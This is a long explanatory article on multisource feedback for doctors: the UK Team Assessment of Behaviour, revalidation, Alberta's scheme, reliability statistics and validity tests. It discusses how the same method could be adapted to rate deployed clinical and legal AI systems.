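# Multisource feedback from nurses, patients and colleagues as a model for evaluating deployed AI

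## How multisource feedback works, and what changes when an AI system is rated

Multisource feedback (MSF) is a way to assess someone's work by collecting structured ratings from several groups of people who see it. Many organisations call it 360-degree assessment. For a hospital doctor, the groups are typically other doctors, nurses, clerical staff and patients, and each person fills in a short questionnaire about what they have observed. People with the same relationship to the doctor, such as nurses, form one rater group.

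The method uses several raters because no single observer sees the whole job. A consultant who hears a trainee present a case on the morning round learns something about the trainee's reasoning but very little about whether the trainee answers calls at night, which the night nurse knows. A similar division of knowledge may exist around the AI systems that now draft clinical notes, answer patients' questions and prepare legal documents. In expert review, a common check on such systems, qualified professionals judge a sample of outputs, usually from the text or record alone. The people who use those outputs, or live with the consequences, might report failures that the experts miss. No published study appears to have applied a full MSF instrument to an AI system, so the evidence on this question is partial, and much of it is about doctors.

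### From management training to medical regulation

Clark Wilson, an American industrial psychologist, developed an early multisource feedback survey between 1970 and 1973 as a teaching tool for his management classes. His students took it into their workplaces, where a manager, the manager's boss, peers and direct reports answered the same questions. Wilson asked about observable behaviour, such as planning and communication, rather than personality. By the mid-1970s, Dow Chemical and several utilities were using the survey.

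Formal peer ratings of doctors began in the United States in the 1980s and in Canada in the 1990s. Regulators and patients wanted more accountability, and conventional examinations could not show whether a doctor was compassionate, honest or respectful. In 1998 Alberta's medical licensing body received 770 complaints, more than half of them about communication between doctor and patient. *Assessment of physician performance in Alberta* (Hall, Violato and colleagues, 1999) describes the scheme the licensing body built in response to such problems. A committee listed 90 attributes of medical performance in a grid and identified who could judge each one. The grid was the basis for separate questionnaires for the doctor, patients, medical peers, consultants and non-physician coworkers. After a pilot with 308 volunteers, the licensing body made the review compulsory for all Alberta doctors every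 five years.

Some consultants in the pilot said they did not know enough about the doctors who referred patients to them to rate those doctors, although their job title had suggested they would. The regulator merged their questionnaire with the one for peers.

MSF is now routine in British medicine. Doctors in the UK must renew their licence through revalidation, and NHS England's *Colleague and patient feedback* says this requires one round of feedback from colleagues and patients in each five-year cycle. The regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), sets the terms in its *Guidance on supporting information for revalidation guide*. Doctors choose their own colleague raters, but must choose "impartially" from across their whole practice and include people who are not doctors. An independent body administers the questionnaire wherever possible. The GMC is stricter about patient feedback,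 and says doctors whose workplace has no system for it should not collect or collate the responses themselves. They might instead ask a colleague to approach consecutive patients or a random sample.

Australia uses a lighter version. Its Medical Board's Professional Performance Framework sets requirements for doctors' continuing education. *Multisource feedback as part of the Medical Board of Australia’s Professional Performance* (Narayanan, Farmer and Greco, 2018) describes MSF as one of several options for reviewing performance under the framework, alongside activities such as peer review of medical records and case discussions.

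### The Team Assessment of Behaviour

Newly qualified doctors in the UK normally spend two years in the Foundation Programme, rotating through placements of about four months. Their MSF form is the Team Assessment of Behaviour (TAB). The current curriculum, which the UK Foundation Programme (2026) revised in June, gives it four domains:

- maintaining trust and professional relationships with patients
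- verbal communication skills
- working with colleagues
- accessibility

For each domain on the TAB form, a rater picks "no concern", "some concern" or "major concern", and must explain any concern in a comment. These concern ratings mark possible problems instead of placing performance on a quality scale. Alberta's form used a quality scale, with five steps from "among the worst" to "among the best" of the physicians the rater knew. TAB has only one passing answer and does not rank the doctors who get it. In an early trial, about two thirds of the volunteer trainees drew no concern from any rater.

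The trainee first rates their own performance on the same four domains, then invites about 15 colleagues, at least ten of whom must reply. They must include two consultants or trained GPs (or specialists of similar experience), one other doctor more senior than a second-year trainee, two senior nurses, and two allied health professionals or other team members, such as ward clerks and secretaries. Horus ePortfolio's *Team assessment of behaviour (TAB)*, a help page for the online portfolio where trainees in England keep their records, allows up to two fellow trainees to count towards this last group. All replies must come from a single placement, within 45 days. The UK Foundation Programme's *Team Assessment of Behaviour (TAB)* page schedules one round in the first placement of each year. For 2025, Health Education England's *Team Assessment of Behaviour (TAB)* page recommended a first window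 from 3 October to 1 December.

Patients do not take part. The programme piloted systematic collection of patient feedback, but found that it had limited value and placed a considerable burden on trainees. It does not use direct patient feedback in formal decisions. Colleagues therefore answer the question about trust with patients, based on what they happen to see or overhear.

The trainee can see which colleagues responded, but not who gave which rating or comment. Supervisors and administrators can see who gave each response but must not reveal it. The portfolio system does not release results to the trainee if fewer than eight people have answered, and in exceptional circumstances the supervisor may withhold them altogether.

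What happens next depends on the educational supervisor, the senior doctor who oversees the trainee's year. The supervisor reads the responses, meets the trainee and records an outcome:

| Responses | Outcome under the 2026 curriculum | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No concern from anyone | Satisfactory | Supervisor and trainee discuss the results |
| "Some concern" from one rater, in one or more domains | Satisfactory | Discussion, with extra support if the supervisor thinks it necessary |
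| "Some concern" from two or more raters, or any "major concern" | Unsatisfactory | Trainee repeats TAB in the next placement; supervisor records an action plan |
| Too few raters, or the wrong mix | Incomplete or invalid | Trainee repeats TAB in the next placement |

The line between the table's second and third rows is less settled than it looks. Under the curriculum, a TAB is unsatisfactory if it contains "anything other than a single rater recording ‘some concern’ for one or more domains". Horus ePortfolio sets aside only "trivial minor concerns which do not require action", which calls for judgement rather than counting. The two rules can therefore give the same doctor different results. If one nurse describes a serious incident and ticks "some concern", the trainee passes under the curriculum but has to repeat the TAB under the portfolio's rule. If two colleagues record petty complaints,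 the trainee has to repeat it under the curriculum but passes under the portfolio's rule.

A supervisor can also exclude a response from the summary, though the portfolio guidance reserves this for exceptional cases in which the feedback is "genuinely out of line with all other feedback" and does nothing constructive for the trainee's development. With ten raters and a career at stake, this is a reasonable protection against a grudge, but it also means the supervisor can discard feedback from the only rater who noticed a problem.

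TAB is mostly about conduct, and the Foundation Programme has a companion process for clinical skill, the Placement Supervision Group. The clinical supervisor, not the trainee, chooses the senior staff who give feedback in this group. This is called third-party nomination. The curriculum uses a group because one professional is unlikely to form a coherent picture of a trainee's overall performance within a single placement.

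### Feedback for learning and assessment for decisions

Formative assessment gives people information so that they can improve, while summative assessment supports a decision, such as whether they may progress. The same questionnaire can do both, and TAB does. The UK Foundation Programme's *Rough Guide to the FP Curriculum 2021 (2026 Revision)* (2026) lists TAB under formative assessments, but no trainee passes the annual review without a satisfactory TAB, and its contents feed into the supervisor's summative report. The full curriculum also lists it among the summative assessments for each progression point. Whitehouse, Higginbotham and colleagues (2015), in *Team assessment of behaviour*, call it "a high stakes assessment", which seems more accurate than calling it formative.

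In revalidation, by contrast, the GMC requires doctors to collect colleague feedback, reflect on it and discuss it at appraisal, but sets no score that they must reach. Alberta's main aim was improvement, and education was voluntary for most doctors, but if the results revealed serious deficiencies, the regulator could then order a detailed evaluation and retraining. Based on the pilot results, Hall and colleagues thought further assessment or directed education might be appropriate for roughly one doctor in ten.

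The purpose of the feedback affects everyone's incentives. A doctor has reason to invite candid critics when the aim is to learn, but friends when a progression decision is pending. Raters may write frankly when the feedback is for a colleague's private benefit and hold back when a job depends on it. The Alberta sequence handles this better than most arrangements because the questionnaire only starts an inquiry, and another method settles it.

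### What changes when the thing rated is an AI system

An AI system's closest equivalents to colleagues are the people who have to use its output, such as the nurse who acts on a discharge summary, the pharmacist who reconciles a medication list, the clerk who books the appointment or the paralegal who files the draft. Patients and clients form another group of raters, though some of them will not know that software wrote what they are reading. Some of TAB's domains carry over more easily than others. Communication needs little change, but for a system that answers at any hour, accessibility would mean whether a person can get past it to a human being. For the self-assessment, the supplier could state in advance how well it expects the system to do in each domain, so that there is at least a prediction to compare with the raters' answers.

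Unlike a doctor, an AI system may become a different system partway through an assessment. A supplier can replace the underlying model, an administrator can edit the standing instructions, and a hospital can connect a new source of records, all without any visible change on the nurse's screen. Ratings gathered over 45 days could therefore cover two different systems if an update falls within that period. To avoid this, each set of ratings has to cover a single version, task and site. TAB already applies a rough form of this rule by requiring all responses to come from one placement. The task matters as much as the version because a system may summarise clinic letters well but answer patients' messages badly, and an average of the two would not help anyone decide what to switch off.

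The system also has no career to protect, and it will not feel hurt, reflect at appraisal or try harder. The formative part of the process therefore moves to the supplier, which can alter the product, and to the hospital or law firm, which can restrict its use, retrain staff or withdraw it. A supplier with a contract at stake has the same temptation as a trainee to pick favourable raters, so the case for third-party nomination is at least as strong as it is for doctors. Anonymity still matters because a nurse may well fear the manager who bought the software. It is an empirical question whether raters become more candid when no junior doctor's future depends on them, and another bias may simply replace sympathy for the trainee.

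The largest difference is scale. A doctor's bad habit affects the people that doctor meets, while a flaw in a widely used AI system can reach thousands, in much the same form each time. Suppose a fault appears at random in one output out of 200, and each nurse reads 20 outputs while a survey is open. The chance that a given nurse encounters the fault is 1 − (199/200)^20, or about 10%. Ten nurses, TAB's minimum number of raters, read 200 outputs in total, and the chance that at least one of them encounters it is about 63%. Among 300 nurses, about 29 would be expected to encounter it.

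Even then, an average score would hardly change, because nine in ten raters saw nothing wrong. Concern ratings with comments would yield up to 29 descriptions of the same fault, though this generously assumes that everyone who encountered it recognised and reported it. For rare faults, TAB's format therefore suits an AI system better than a quality scale does.

TAB's decision rule does not transfer so well to an AI system. Two raters reporting "some concern" is a meaningful signal among ten raters but almost inevitable among 300. Reviewers would have to look for matching concerns, or for a rate of concern that rises after an update, and would still have to act at once on a single credible report of a dangerous dose. The power to exclude an outlying response would be harder to defend, because the first report of a rare fault will also be an outlier.

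### Who is placed to see which failure

Alberta's committee listed what was worth judging, then asked who could judge each item. The table below applies the same method to a clinical or legal AI system. The examples are invented, and which raters are matched to which items is a hypothesis based on who handles what.

| Type of failure | Example | Well placed to see it | Expert reading the output alone |
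|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Wrong dose; a court case that does not exist | Pharmacist or paralegal who checks the source; patient, for his or her own history | Well placed |
| Omission | An allergy that the patient mentioned is missing from the note | Patient or client, who was present; nurse who needed the item | Poorly placed without the recording or full file |
| Poor fit with workflow | The summary arrives after the ward handover | Nurses, clerks, pharmacists | Very poorly placed |
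| Misleading tone | Soothing words about a result that needs urgent action | Patient or client, who can report what he or she understood | Can judge the wording, not its effect |
| Failure to hand over | The system keeps answering when it should pass the case to a person | Patient who could not reach anyone; staff who received the case late | Placed to see it only with the whole exchange |

On this hypothesis, expert review is strongest on factual error, and the other rater groups add most on omission and workflow. But raters who are well placed to notice a problem may still miss it or not report it. A patient may have no way of knowing that a calm, fluent explanation is false, and may rate it highly. A busy nurse may correct a faulty summary in ten seconds and never mention it. Experts would also do better on several rows if they had the recording and the full file, so part of any advantage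 for users might come from having more information.

The most direct evidence for or against the table is unique detection, where one source finds a failure that all the others miss. If nurses reported only failures that expert reviewers had already found in the same outputs, the table's placements for omission and workflow would be wrong.

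## Measurement studies: how many raters are needed and what their scores measure

Colleagues who rate the same doctor rarely give identical scores. One nurse may mark everybody harshly, while another may have met the doctor only on quiet shifts. Anyone using the average needs to know how much it would change if different colleagues had filled in the forms. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a way to estimate this by separating the variation in scores by source.

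### The reliability formula

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. In its simplest form, generalizability theory splits the variance of individual ratings into two parts:

- B, the variance between doctors: how far apart the doctors would be if an unlimited number of raters scored each of them
- W, the variance within doctors: how much raters of the same doctor disagree

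Averaging the scores of k raters leaves B as it is and shrinks the disagreement to W/k. Reliability is the share of the variance in the doctors' average scores that reflects real differences between them:

reliability = B / (B + W/k) = kB / (kB + W)

Team Observation is an MSF form for UK trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, and its developers later created TAB. *Team observation* (2009) covers six years of the form's use at one university hospital, with 1,719 forms about 113 doctors. Raters scored four areas of behaviour from 1 ("needs serious attention") to 4 ("outstanding"), so a form's total could range from 4 to 16. The 839 forms from the doctors' first assessments gave B = 1.54 and W = 3.02.

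With one rater, reliability is 1.54 / (1.54 + 3.02) = 0.34, so about two thirds of the variation in scores is disagreement between raters about the same doctor. With eight raters, reliability is (8 × 1.54) / (8 × 1.54 + 3.02) = 0.80.

The same figures give the standard error of a doctor's average score, √(W/k). It measures how far the average would typically move, in points on the rating scale, with a new set of raters. The 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

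| Raters | Reliability | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.74 | ±3.4 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.78 | ±1.5 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.61 | ±1.2 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.45 | ±0.9 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.32 | ±0.6 |

Suppose a trainee's eight raters give an average total of 12, equivalent to "fine" in all four areas. The plausible range for that trainee's true average is 10.8 to 13.2. This is wide compared with the spread of true averages across trainees, which have a standard deviation of only 1.24 points (the square root of B). Even with a reliability of 0.80, many trainees' ranges overlap.

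*Team observation* wrongly describes a coefficient of 0.80 as a four in five chance that a difference between two trainees is real. The coefficient is a share of variance, not a probability. If the scores followed a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two trainees picked at random would really be the better one about 85% of the time with eight raters, and about 70% of the time with one. For two trainees with nearly equal scores, the chance would be close to 50%.

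"Better" here means only better in the average opinion of raters like these. If colleagues consistently mistake charm for competence, a charming but careless doctor gets a reliably high score.

### How many raters other studies required

Estimates from other places vary a good deal. Ramsey and colleagues calculated in 1996 that peer ratings of practising physicians needed 10 to 11 responses per physician for a reliability of 0.70. *Multisource feedback to assess pediatric practice* (Al Alawi, Al Ansari and colleagues, 2013) reviewed six studies and found higher values in Canada, at 0.78 with eight peers, 0.85 with eight co-workers and 0.87 with 25 patients. Similar numbers have become a rule of thumb in the field. *Assessing anaesthesiology and intensive care specialty physicians* (Carenzo, Cena and colleagues, 2021) describes MSF for 64 residents in Italy. The team started from an earlier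 review across many specialties, which put the minimum at eight medical colleagues, eight co-workers and 25 patients, but cut the patient target to 12 because residents expected trouble collecting the forms. Even so, only 31 residents returned any.

In the largest study, *GMC Multi-Source Feedback Study*, Campbell, Hill and colleagues (2012) analysed questionnaires from 17,012 colleagues and 30,333 patients about 1,065 doctors at 11 sites in England and Wales. They concluded that a doctor needs ratings from 15 colleagues or 34 patients for a reliability above 0.70, up from eight and 22 in their own earlier work. They attribute the increase to everyday working conditions, untrained raters and a more conservative calculation.

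Overeem, Wollersheim and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of physicians' professional performance*, reached the lowest figures. They studied 146 physicians in 26 Dutch hospitals, with ratings from 864 peers, 894 co-workers and about 1,900 patients, and concluded that five peers, five co-workers and 11 patients were enough for a reliability of 0.70. However, they assumed that the ratio of raters to reliability stays roughly constant, when each extra rater actually adds less than the one before. The paper's own variance components for peers are 0.06 between physicians and 0.42 for the residual. If that residual is the disagreement between single raters, as it appears to be, five peers reach a reliability of 0.42, and 0.70 takes 17. On the same reading, 0.70 takes seven co-workers (variance components of 0.16 and 0.45) and 27 patients (0.093 and 1.07).

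Overeem and colleagues also placed confidence intervals around the scores and found no physician below their standard of 6.0 on a nine-point scale. The average peer rating was 8.37, and a physician's average score from five peers has a standard error of about 0.29 points. Five peer ratings are therefore enough to show that a typical physician is well above 6.0, but not to tell which of two physicians is better.

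The last column of the table below shows each result converted to the same target with the formula. The table includes a Swiss study, *A german-language competency-based multisource feedback instrument for residents* (Hennel, Subotic and colleagues, 2020), which ran MSF twice at a children's hospital.

| Study | Raters | Published result | Raters needed for 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Team observation* | Team leaders | 8 for 0.80 | 5 |
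| Ramsey | Peers | 10 to 11 for 0.70 | 10 to 11 |
| Al Alawi and colleagues, Canadian results | Peers | 8 for 0.78 | 6 |
| | Co-workers | 8 for 0.85 | 4 |
| | Patients | 25 for 0.87 | 9 |
| Overeem and colleagues | Peers | 5 for 0.70 | 17 |
| | Co-workers | 5 for 0.70 | 7 |
| | Patients | 11 for 0.70 | 27 |
| Campbell and colleagues | Colleagues | 15 for 0.70 | 15 |
| | Patients | 34 for 0.70 | 34 |
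| Hennel and colleagues, first round | Doctors and nurses | 12 for 0.60 | 19 |
| Hennel and colleagues, second round | Doctors and nurses | 12 for 0.80 | 7 |

### Why the numbers differ

Even when studies use the same target, the number of raters needed ranges from 4 to 19 for colleagues and from 9 to 34 for patients. Much of this variation has little to do with the quality of the questionnaire.

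The Swiss study shows this best, because the hospital and the form stayed the same. Reliability rose from 0.60 to 0.80 between the rounds, and Hennel and colleagues conclude that experience with the instrument matters. But the raters did not agree more closely in the second round. The variance due to raters, after averaging over about 12 of them, was 0.021 in the first round and 0.024 in the second. Reliability rose because the variance between residents almost tripled, from 0.032 to 0.093. Perhaps practised raters used more of the scale, or perhaps the 32 residents who took part again differed more from one another than the original 47 did. By the formula, the standard error of a resident's average was about 0.15 points on a five-point scale in both rounds, so individual scores were no more precise even though the reliability had gone from mediocre to good. (The paper reports larger standard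 errors, which do not follow from its variance components.)

Reliability thus depends on both who is being compared and how well they are measured. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a paper on automated essay scoring, similarly concludes from earlier research on writing tests that dependability is a property of the design and the population, "not of the instrument alone".

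The number of raters needed also depends on who they are. In the Dutch data, patients disagreed about the same physician more than twice as much as co-workers did (a variance of 1.07 against 0.45). A patient usually judges a few consultations in light of their own illness, while a nurse may have seen months of work. Patients' average scores also varied less from one physician to the next, which further increases the number of patients needed.

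For Team Observation, the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists invited the team leader in each area to rate the trainee only after discussion with other members of the team. One form could therefore combine several people's views, with some of their disagreement already averaged out. In the GMC study, doctors nominated their own colleagues as raters, and each colleague answered alone. Team Observation therefore had an advantage that its figures do not show, because eight of its forms could contain more evidence than eight GMC forms.

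Scores also vary with timing. *The Reliability of Multisource Feedback in Competency-Based Assessment Programs* (Moonen-van Loon, Overeem and colleagues, 2015) used data on 428 residents who went through 586 rounds of MSF with 5,020 assessors. A reliability of 0.80 required either two rounds with at least ten physicians and ten non-physicians in each (at least 40 questionnaires in total) or three rounds with five of each (30 in total). Scores from a single round partly reflect circumstances at the time, such as a difficult placement, and adding raters in the same month does not average these out. The researchers advise caution with scores from a single round.

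Cronbach's alpha, which MSF papers often report as reliability, measures whether the items on a questionnaire rise and fall together, not whether raters agree. Raters who tick the same box all the way down the page raise alpha even if other raters disagree with them. Carenzo and colleagues report generalizability coefficients of 0.92 to 0.98 with about nine raters per group, very close to their alphas. By the formula, a single rater would then have a reliability of 0.58 to 0.84, far above the 0.34 for Team Observation. Agreement between items probably accounts for much of this high reliability.

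### What disagreement consists of

Individual raters score consistently over time but disagree with each other, so W shouldn't be treated as random noise. When Campbell et al. had some patients and colleagues complete the same questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, the two overall scores correlated at 0.83 for patients and 0.85 for colleagues. Yet their requirement of 15 colleagues for a reliability of 0.70 implies that one colleague's score has a reliability of only about 0.13 for telling doctors apart. For one patient, the figure is about 0.06.

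Most of W in that study therefore seems to consist of stable differences between raters. Raters differ in how strict they are (see the section on rater bias) and in what they have seen. *Team observation* says that a minimum number of raters will always be necessary, partly because raters may have experienced different amounts of good or bad behaviour from the trainee. The usual MSF design cannot separate the two explanations, because each doctor has a different set of raters. It counts a low score as error whether it comes from a severe nurse or from the only nurse who saw the doctor shout at a patient.

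### What the scores measure

MSF questionnaires often have 15 to 40 items, and feedback reports may show a separate score for each. Factor analysis tests whether the items measure separate things. If people who score high on one item nearly always score high on the others, a single underlying factor can summarize them all. Principal component analysis, the version most MSF studies use, finds the weighted combination of items that accounts for the most variance, then repeats this for the remaining variance.

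In Team Observation, one component, which the researchers interpret as interpersonal behaviour, accounted for 76% of the variance across the four areas. Hennel and colleagues wrote 15 items to cover seven professional roles and also found a single factor, which accounted for 53.5% of the variance in the first round and 62% in the second. Two factors are also common. Ramsey and colleagues found one for clinical skill and one for humanistic qualities, which together accounted for nearly 90% of the variance. The GMC colleague questionnaire separated probity and health from everything else. Carenzo and colleagues reported two factors with a correlation of 0.81, so residents who scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

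Overeem and colleagues disagree, arguing that Dutch physicians can distinguish between aspects of a colleague's performance. Their peer questionnaire produced six factors and their co-worker questionnaire three. The correlations between the peer factors, from about 0.3 to 0.55, partly support their argument. But the first peer factor explained 42% of the variance, and the other five only 4% to 8% each. The researchers kept every factor that explained more variance than one average item, which is a generous rule for a questionnaire with about 30 items. Their patient questionnaire had only one factor.

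A dominant factor has two possible causes. One is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of the doctor influences every answer. The other is that the qualities really go together, as they might if a conscientious doctor both keeps good notes and treats nurses well. Factor analysis cannot tell these apart because both produce the same correlations.

It also describes ordinary variation better than rare problems. One component dominated Team Observation, but the form's best single area (relationship with colleagues) would have identified only half of the trainees with unsatisfactory scores, while three areas would have identified 94%. An item can add almost nothing to the overall variance and still be the only one that reveals a particular problem. Hennel and colleagues kept all 15 items partly for this reason, since a rater may not think to comment on a task that the form does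 not mention.

Scores from different rater groups are less closely related than scores on different items. In the Dutch study, peer and co-worker scores had a correlation of 0.35, while patient scores had correlations of 0.21 with peer scores and 0.22 with co-worker scores. Unreliable scores lower these correlations, which can be corrected by dividing each one by the square root of the product of the two groups' reliabilities. Using the variance components above, the corrected correlations are roughly 0.6 for peers and co-workers, 0.4 for peers and patients, and 0.35 for co-workers and patients. The three groups' opinions evidently differ in part. The GMC results are consistent with this. Among doctors with enough questionnaires, 18 had unusually low overall scores from colleagues only, 14 from patients only, and one from both.

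High scores make all these comparisons harder. Fewer than 1% of answers on the main items of the GMC questionnaires were below "satisfactory". In Team Observation, more than 94% of ratings were "fine" or better, and raters chose "outstanding" 38% of the time, although the College had meant them to use it sparingly. In the GMC study, the lower and upper quartiles were close on every item, so a slight difference in tone between colleagues could change a doctor's rank. Campbell and colleagues also applied Rasch analysis, a stricter test of whether answers form a proper scale. The results raised concerns about how well the questions suited the doctors taking part, the "less than satisfactory" option, and whether the items formed a coherent whole. Campbell and colleagues recommended that the questionnaires be used mainly for formative purposes for the first two or three years.

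### Applying the measurements to an AI system

A hospital that deploys one AI system has no group to compare, as it would with doctors, so B is zero and the formula gives a reliability of zero, even if 300 nurses agree almost perfectly about the system. A supplier that advertises "reliability of 0.90" for user ratings of a single product would be either using another statistic, such as alpha, or comparing the product with others, which it should name.

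The standard error still applies to a single version of a system. It is the standard deviation of the users' scores divided by the square root of the number of users. The useful comparisons are between versions, tasks or sites. The standard error of the difference between two independent averages is √(W₁/k₁ + W₂/k₂), where W is the variance of the users' scores in each group and k is the number of users.

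If users of a note-writing system disagree as much as the Team Observation raters did, comparing 30 users before an update with 30 others after it gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.9 points for the change on the 4-to-16 scale, so a half-point drop could easily be due to chance. With 100 users each time, the margin is about ±0.5. Having the same users rate both versions would largely cancel out each person's habitual severity. The stability of the GMC scores over two weeks suggests that this would help considerably.

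Recruiting enough raters should be easier for an AI system than for a doctor. In the GMC study, doctors took a median of 49 days to collect 22 patient questionnaires. A widely used AI system may have that many users in an hour, so a hospital could finish a survey before the supplier changes the model.

Thresholds are harder to set. Campbell and colleagues suggest advising doctors whose score on an item falls two standard deviations below the average, and urging further testing for those who fall three below. This requires a large population of comparable doctors and a shared questionnaire. Until many hospitals rate many products on the same form, a buyer would have to set an absolute standard in advance, as the Dutch researchers did with 6.0 out of 9, and check that the whole confidence interval lies above it.

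The choice of sites can matter more than the number of users. Nurses in one hospital share the same record system, training and local settings, so their scores may all be high or low together. The squared standard error for a supplier's general claim is S divided by the number of sites, plus W divided by the total number of users, where S is the variance between sites. If W is again 3.02 and S is 0.2, 300 users in a single hospital give a standard error of 0.46 points, whereas 30 users in each of ten hospitals give 0.17. Adding more users in the single hospital could not bring the error below 0.45.

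AI researchers have met this limit in automated tests. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory to AI agents, which use software tools to complete tasks in several steps. They analyzed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks, or standard test sets. Each agent combined an underlying model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete agents but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the underlying models, because some models did better with some scaffolds than with others. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of rankings across different kinds of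 task from 0.44 to 0.75.

These were pass-or-fail results on tasks, but the same reasoning applies to human ratings. A hospital uses the complete system, including its connection to the patient record, and should rate the whole system. Good ratings of that system in one hospital are weak evidence about the same model inside another company's product.

Averages over different tasks can be just as unreliable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports safety scores for six models on four benchmarks under four scaffolds. The confidence interval for the combined score's reliability ran from 0 to 0.88, so the data could not show whether the score was worthless or very good for ranking models. About 59% of the random variation arose because models that did relatively well on one benchmark did relatively badly on another. The projected reliability with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks was only 0.51.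 A single user rating that covers several kinds of document could have the same weakness.

Questionnaire items for an AI system might be more vulnerable to the halo effect than those for doctors. A doctor's courtesy and carefulness may have a common cause, but software can write polite, fluent prose around an invented dose, so a strong correlation between users' ratings of its tone and accuracy could be a sign of the halo effect. A hospital could check by giving some users a summary with one deliberate omission and seeing whether only the completeness score falls. Separate items would still be worth keeping for the comments they prompt, even if their scores all measured one general impression.

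A precise average can also hide a rare, serious failure. On a five-point scale, if one user in 100 encounters a dangerous error and gives a 1 instead of a 5, the average falls by only 0.04. Surveying more users narrows the confidence interval around that average but doesn't make the error easier to see. The theory also counts the low score as disagreement, as it does the scores of users who are merely strict. That is reasonable for estimating a typical opinion, but here the low score is evidence of a dangerous error, and someone has to read the comment that came with it.

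## Tests against known problems: does the feedback identify doctors with professionalism lapses?

Raters can agree closely about a doctor and still miss a serious lapse. To test whether MSF identifies professionalism lapses, researchers need doctors whose lapses are known from another source. Sensitivity is the share of these doctors whom the feedback flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of doctors without lapses whom it also flags. Researchers need both figures because a form that flagged every doctor would have perfect sensitivity but a false alarm rate of 100%.

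Few researchers have tested whether the feedback identifies doctors with professionalism lapses. *Team observation* notes that almost all the published work concentrated on the content of the forms and on generalizability. Such tests are difficult partly because conduct changes over time, and its final outcomes may appear only years later, when many other things have influenced them.

### Doctors already under investigation

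The most direct test comes from the UK. For *Factors that might undermine the validity of patient and multi-source feedback*, Archer and McAvoy (2011) worked with the National Clinical Assessment Service (NCAS), which advised the health service on doctors whose performance caused concern. Any NHS organisation could refer a doctor, according to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, and NCAS carried out a full assessment if the case was serious enough.

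Archer and McAvoy used established questionnaires to collect ratings of these doctors from colleagues and patients, then compared the scores with those of a reference cohort from an earlier study. Each doctor nominated some of the colleagues and the referring body nominated others, so the researchers could compare the two groups' ratings of the same doctors.

Colleagues rated the NCAS doctors significantly lower than the reference cohort, but only 19 of them (28%, which implies a group of about 68) scored less than satisfactory. When Archer and McAvoy counted only the raters named by the referring body, the share rose to 50%. If every referred doctor had a serious problem, these percentages would be the sensitivity of MSF under the two ways of choosing raters. Both are rough estimates because the group was small. With 68 doctors, the 95% confidence interval around 28% runs from about 19%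 to 40%.

The patient questionnaires showed little sign of the doctors' problems. Only one doctor scored below average, and the group as a whole did not score significantly lower than the reference cohort. ("Below average" presumably refers to a point on the questionnaire's scale, since about half of any ordinary group would score below the median.) Archer and McAvoy conclude that this challenges the validity of patient feedback as currently designed. A doctor who bullies nurses or ignores calls from the ward may still be pleasant in a consultation, which could explain part of the result. But it is hard to explain the result entirely this way, because some of the concerns that led to a referral must have involved patient care.

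### What a referral proves

Referral to NCAS is an imperfect marker of professionalism lapses. NCAS dealt with concerns about performance in general, and some of the referred doctors may have had gaps in clinical knowledge, poor health or a bad relationship with a manager, so a questionnaire about conduct should not flag all of them.

Suppose that 70% of the referred doctors really had a problem that colleagues could see, and that the feedback flagged 5% of the others by mistake. The sensitivity, s, then has to satisfy

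0.70 × s + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.28

which makes it 38% rather than 28%. With the referring body's raters it would be 69% rather than 50%. The 70% is invented, but it shows how much the answer depends on what a referral means.

In other respects the test was easier than ordinary use would be. These cases were serious enough for NCAS to take on, and a serious lapse is easier to notice than a mild one. The employer had also probably heard about many of the problems from colleagues, so asking colleagues again partly repeats the original complaint. Some raters may also have known that the doctor was in trouble. A hospital would want MSF to reveal problems that nobody has reported yet, and its sensitivity to those could be much lower than 28%.

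Doctors without a referral are also an imperfect comparison group. Donaldson and others examined 11 years of NCAS referrals in *BMJ Quality & Safety*. Pulse reports that they found about five in every 1,000 NHS doctors prompted concerns each year, and that doctors late in their careers were six times more likely to be referred. Age might affect performance, or employers might watch older doctors more closely. In either case, some doctors without a referral will have problems that their employer has missed or tolerated. If colleagues rate these doctors badly, a researcher who relies on referrals to identify problems will wrongly count the ratings as false alarms.

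### Who chooses the raters

The jump from 28% to 50% is the best evidence for third-party nomination, but it has more than one possible explanation. A doctor under investigation has good reason to name friends, while the referring body already believes something is wrong and may name the people who complained. Archer and McAvoy collected demographic information on the raters, but it did not explain the difference.

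Chance may also have contributed. Averages from fewer raters are noisier, so more of them fall below a fixed threshold even when raters think equally well of the doctors. However, the referring body's raters gave significantly lower scores overall, which noise would not produce.

A smaller comparison gives similar evidence. In *An Investigation into the use of multi-source feedback (MSF)*, Brown, Drury and colleagues asked specialist trainees to give one questionnaire to a colleague of their choice and another to their clinical supervisor. Across 40 pairs of forms, the chosen colleagues gave higher scores than the supervisors. This does not isolate the effect of letting trainees choose, because supervisors may judge trainees more strictly than colleagues do, regardless of who chooses the raters.

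Nobody seems to have measured how third-party raters score ordinary doctors in the same scheme. Archer and McAvoy had such raters only for doctors already under suspicion. If raters nominated by a referring body are harsh about everyone, they would flag more of the doctors who have problems, but also more of those who don't.

Team Observation is somewhat reassuring because team leaders gave the vast majority of trainees good marks even though trainees could not choose their raters. The Royal College behind it did not allow that choice because multisource feedback was new and the results might have looked less credible. But team leaders had to consult their teams before filling in the forms, partly so that an isolated anecdote would not harm a trainee, and this probably softened some criticism.

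### Screening ordinary trainees

When a programme rates all its trainees, nobody knows beforehand which of them have a problem, so nobody can compare the number the form flags with the number it should have flagged.

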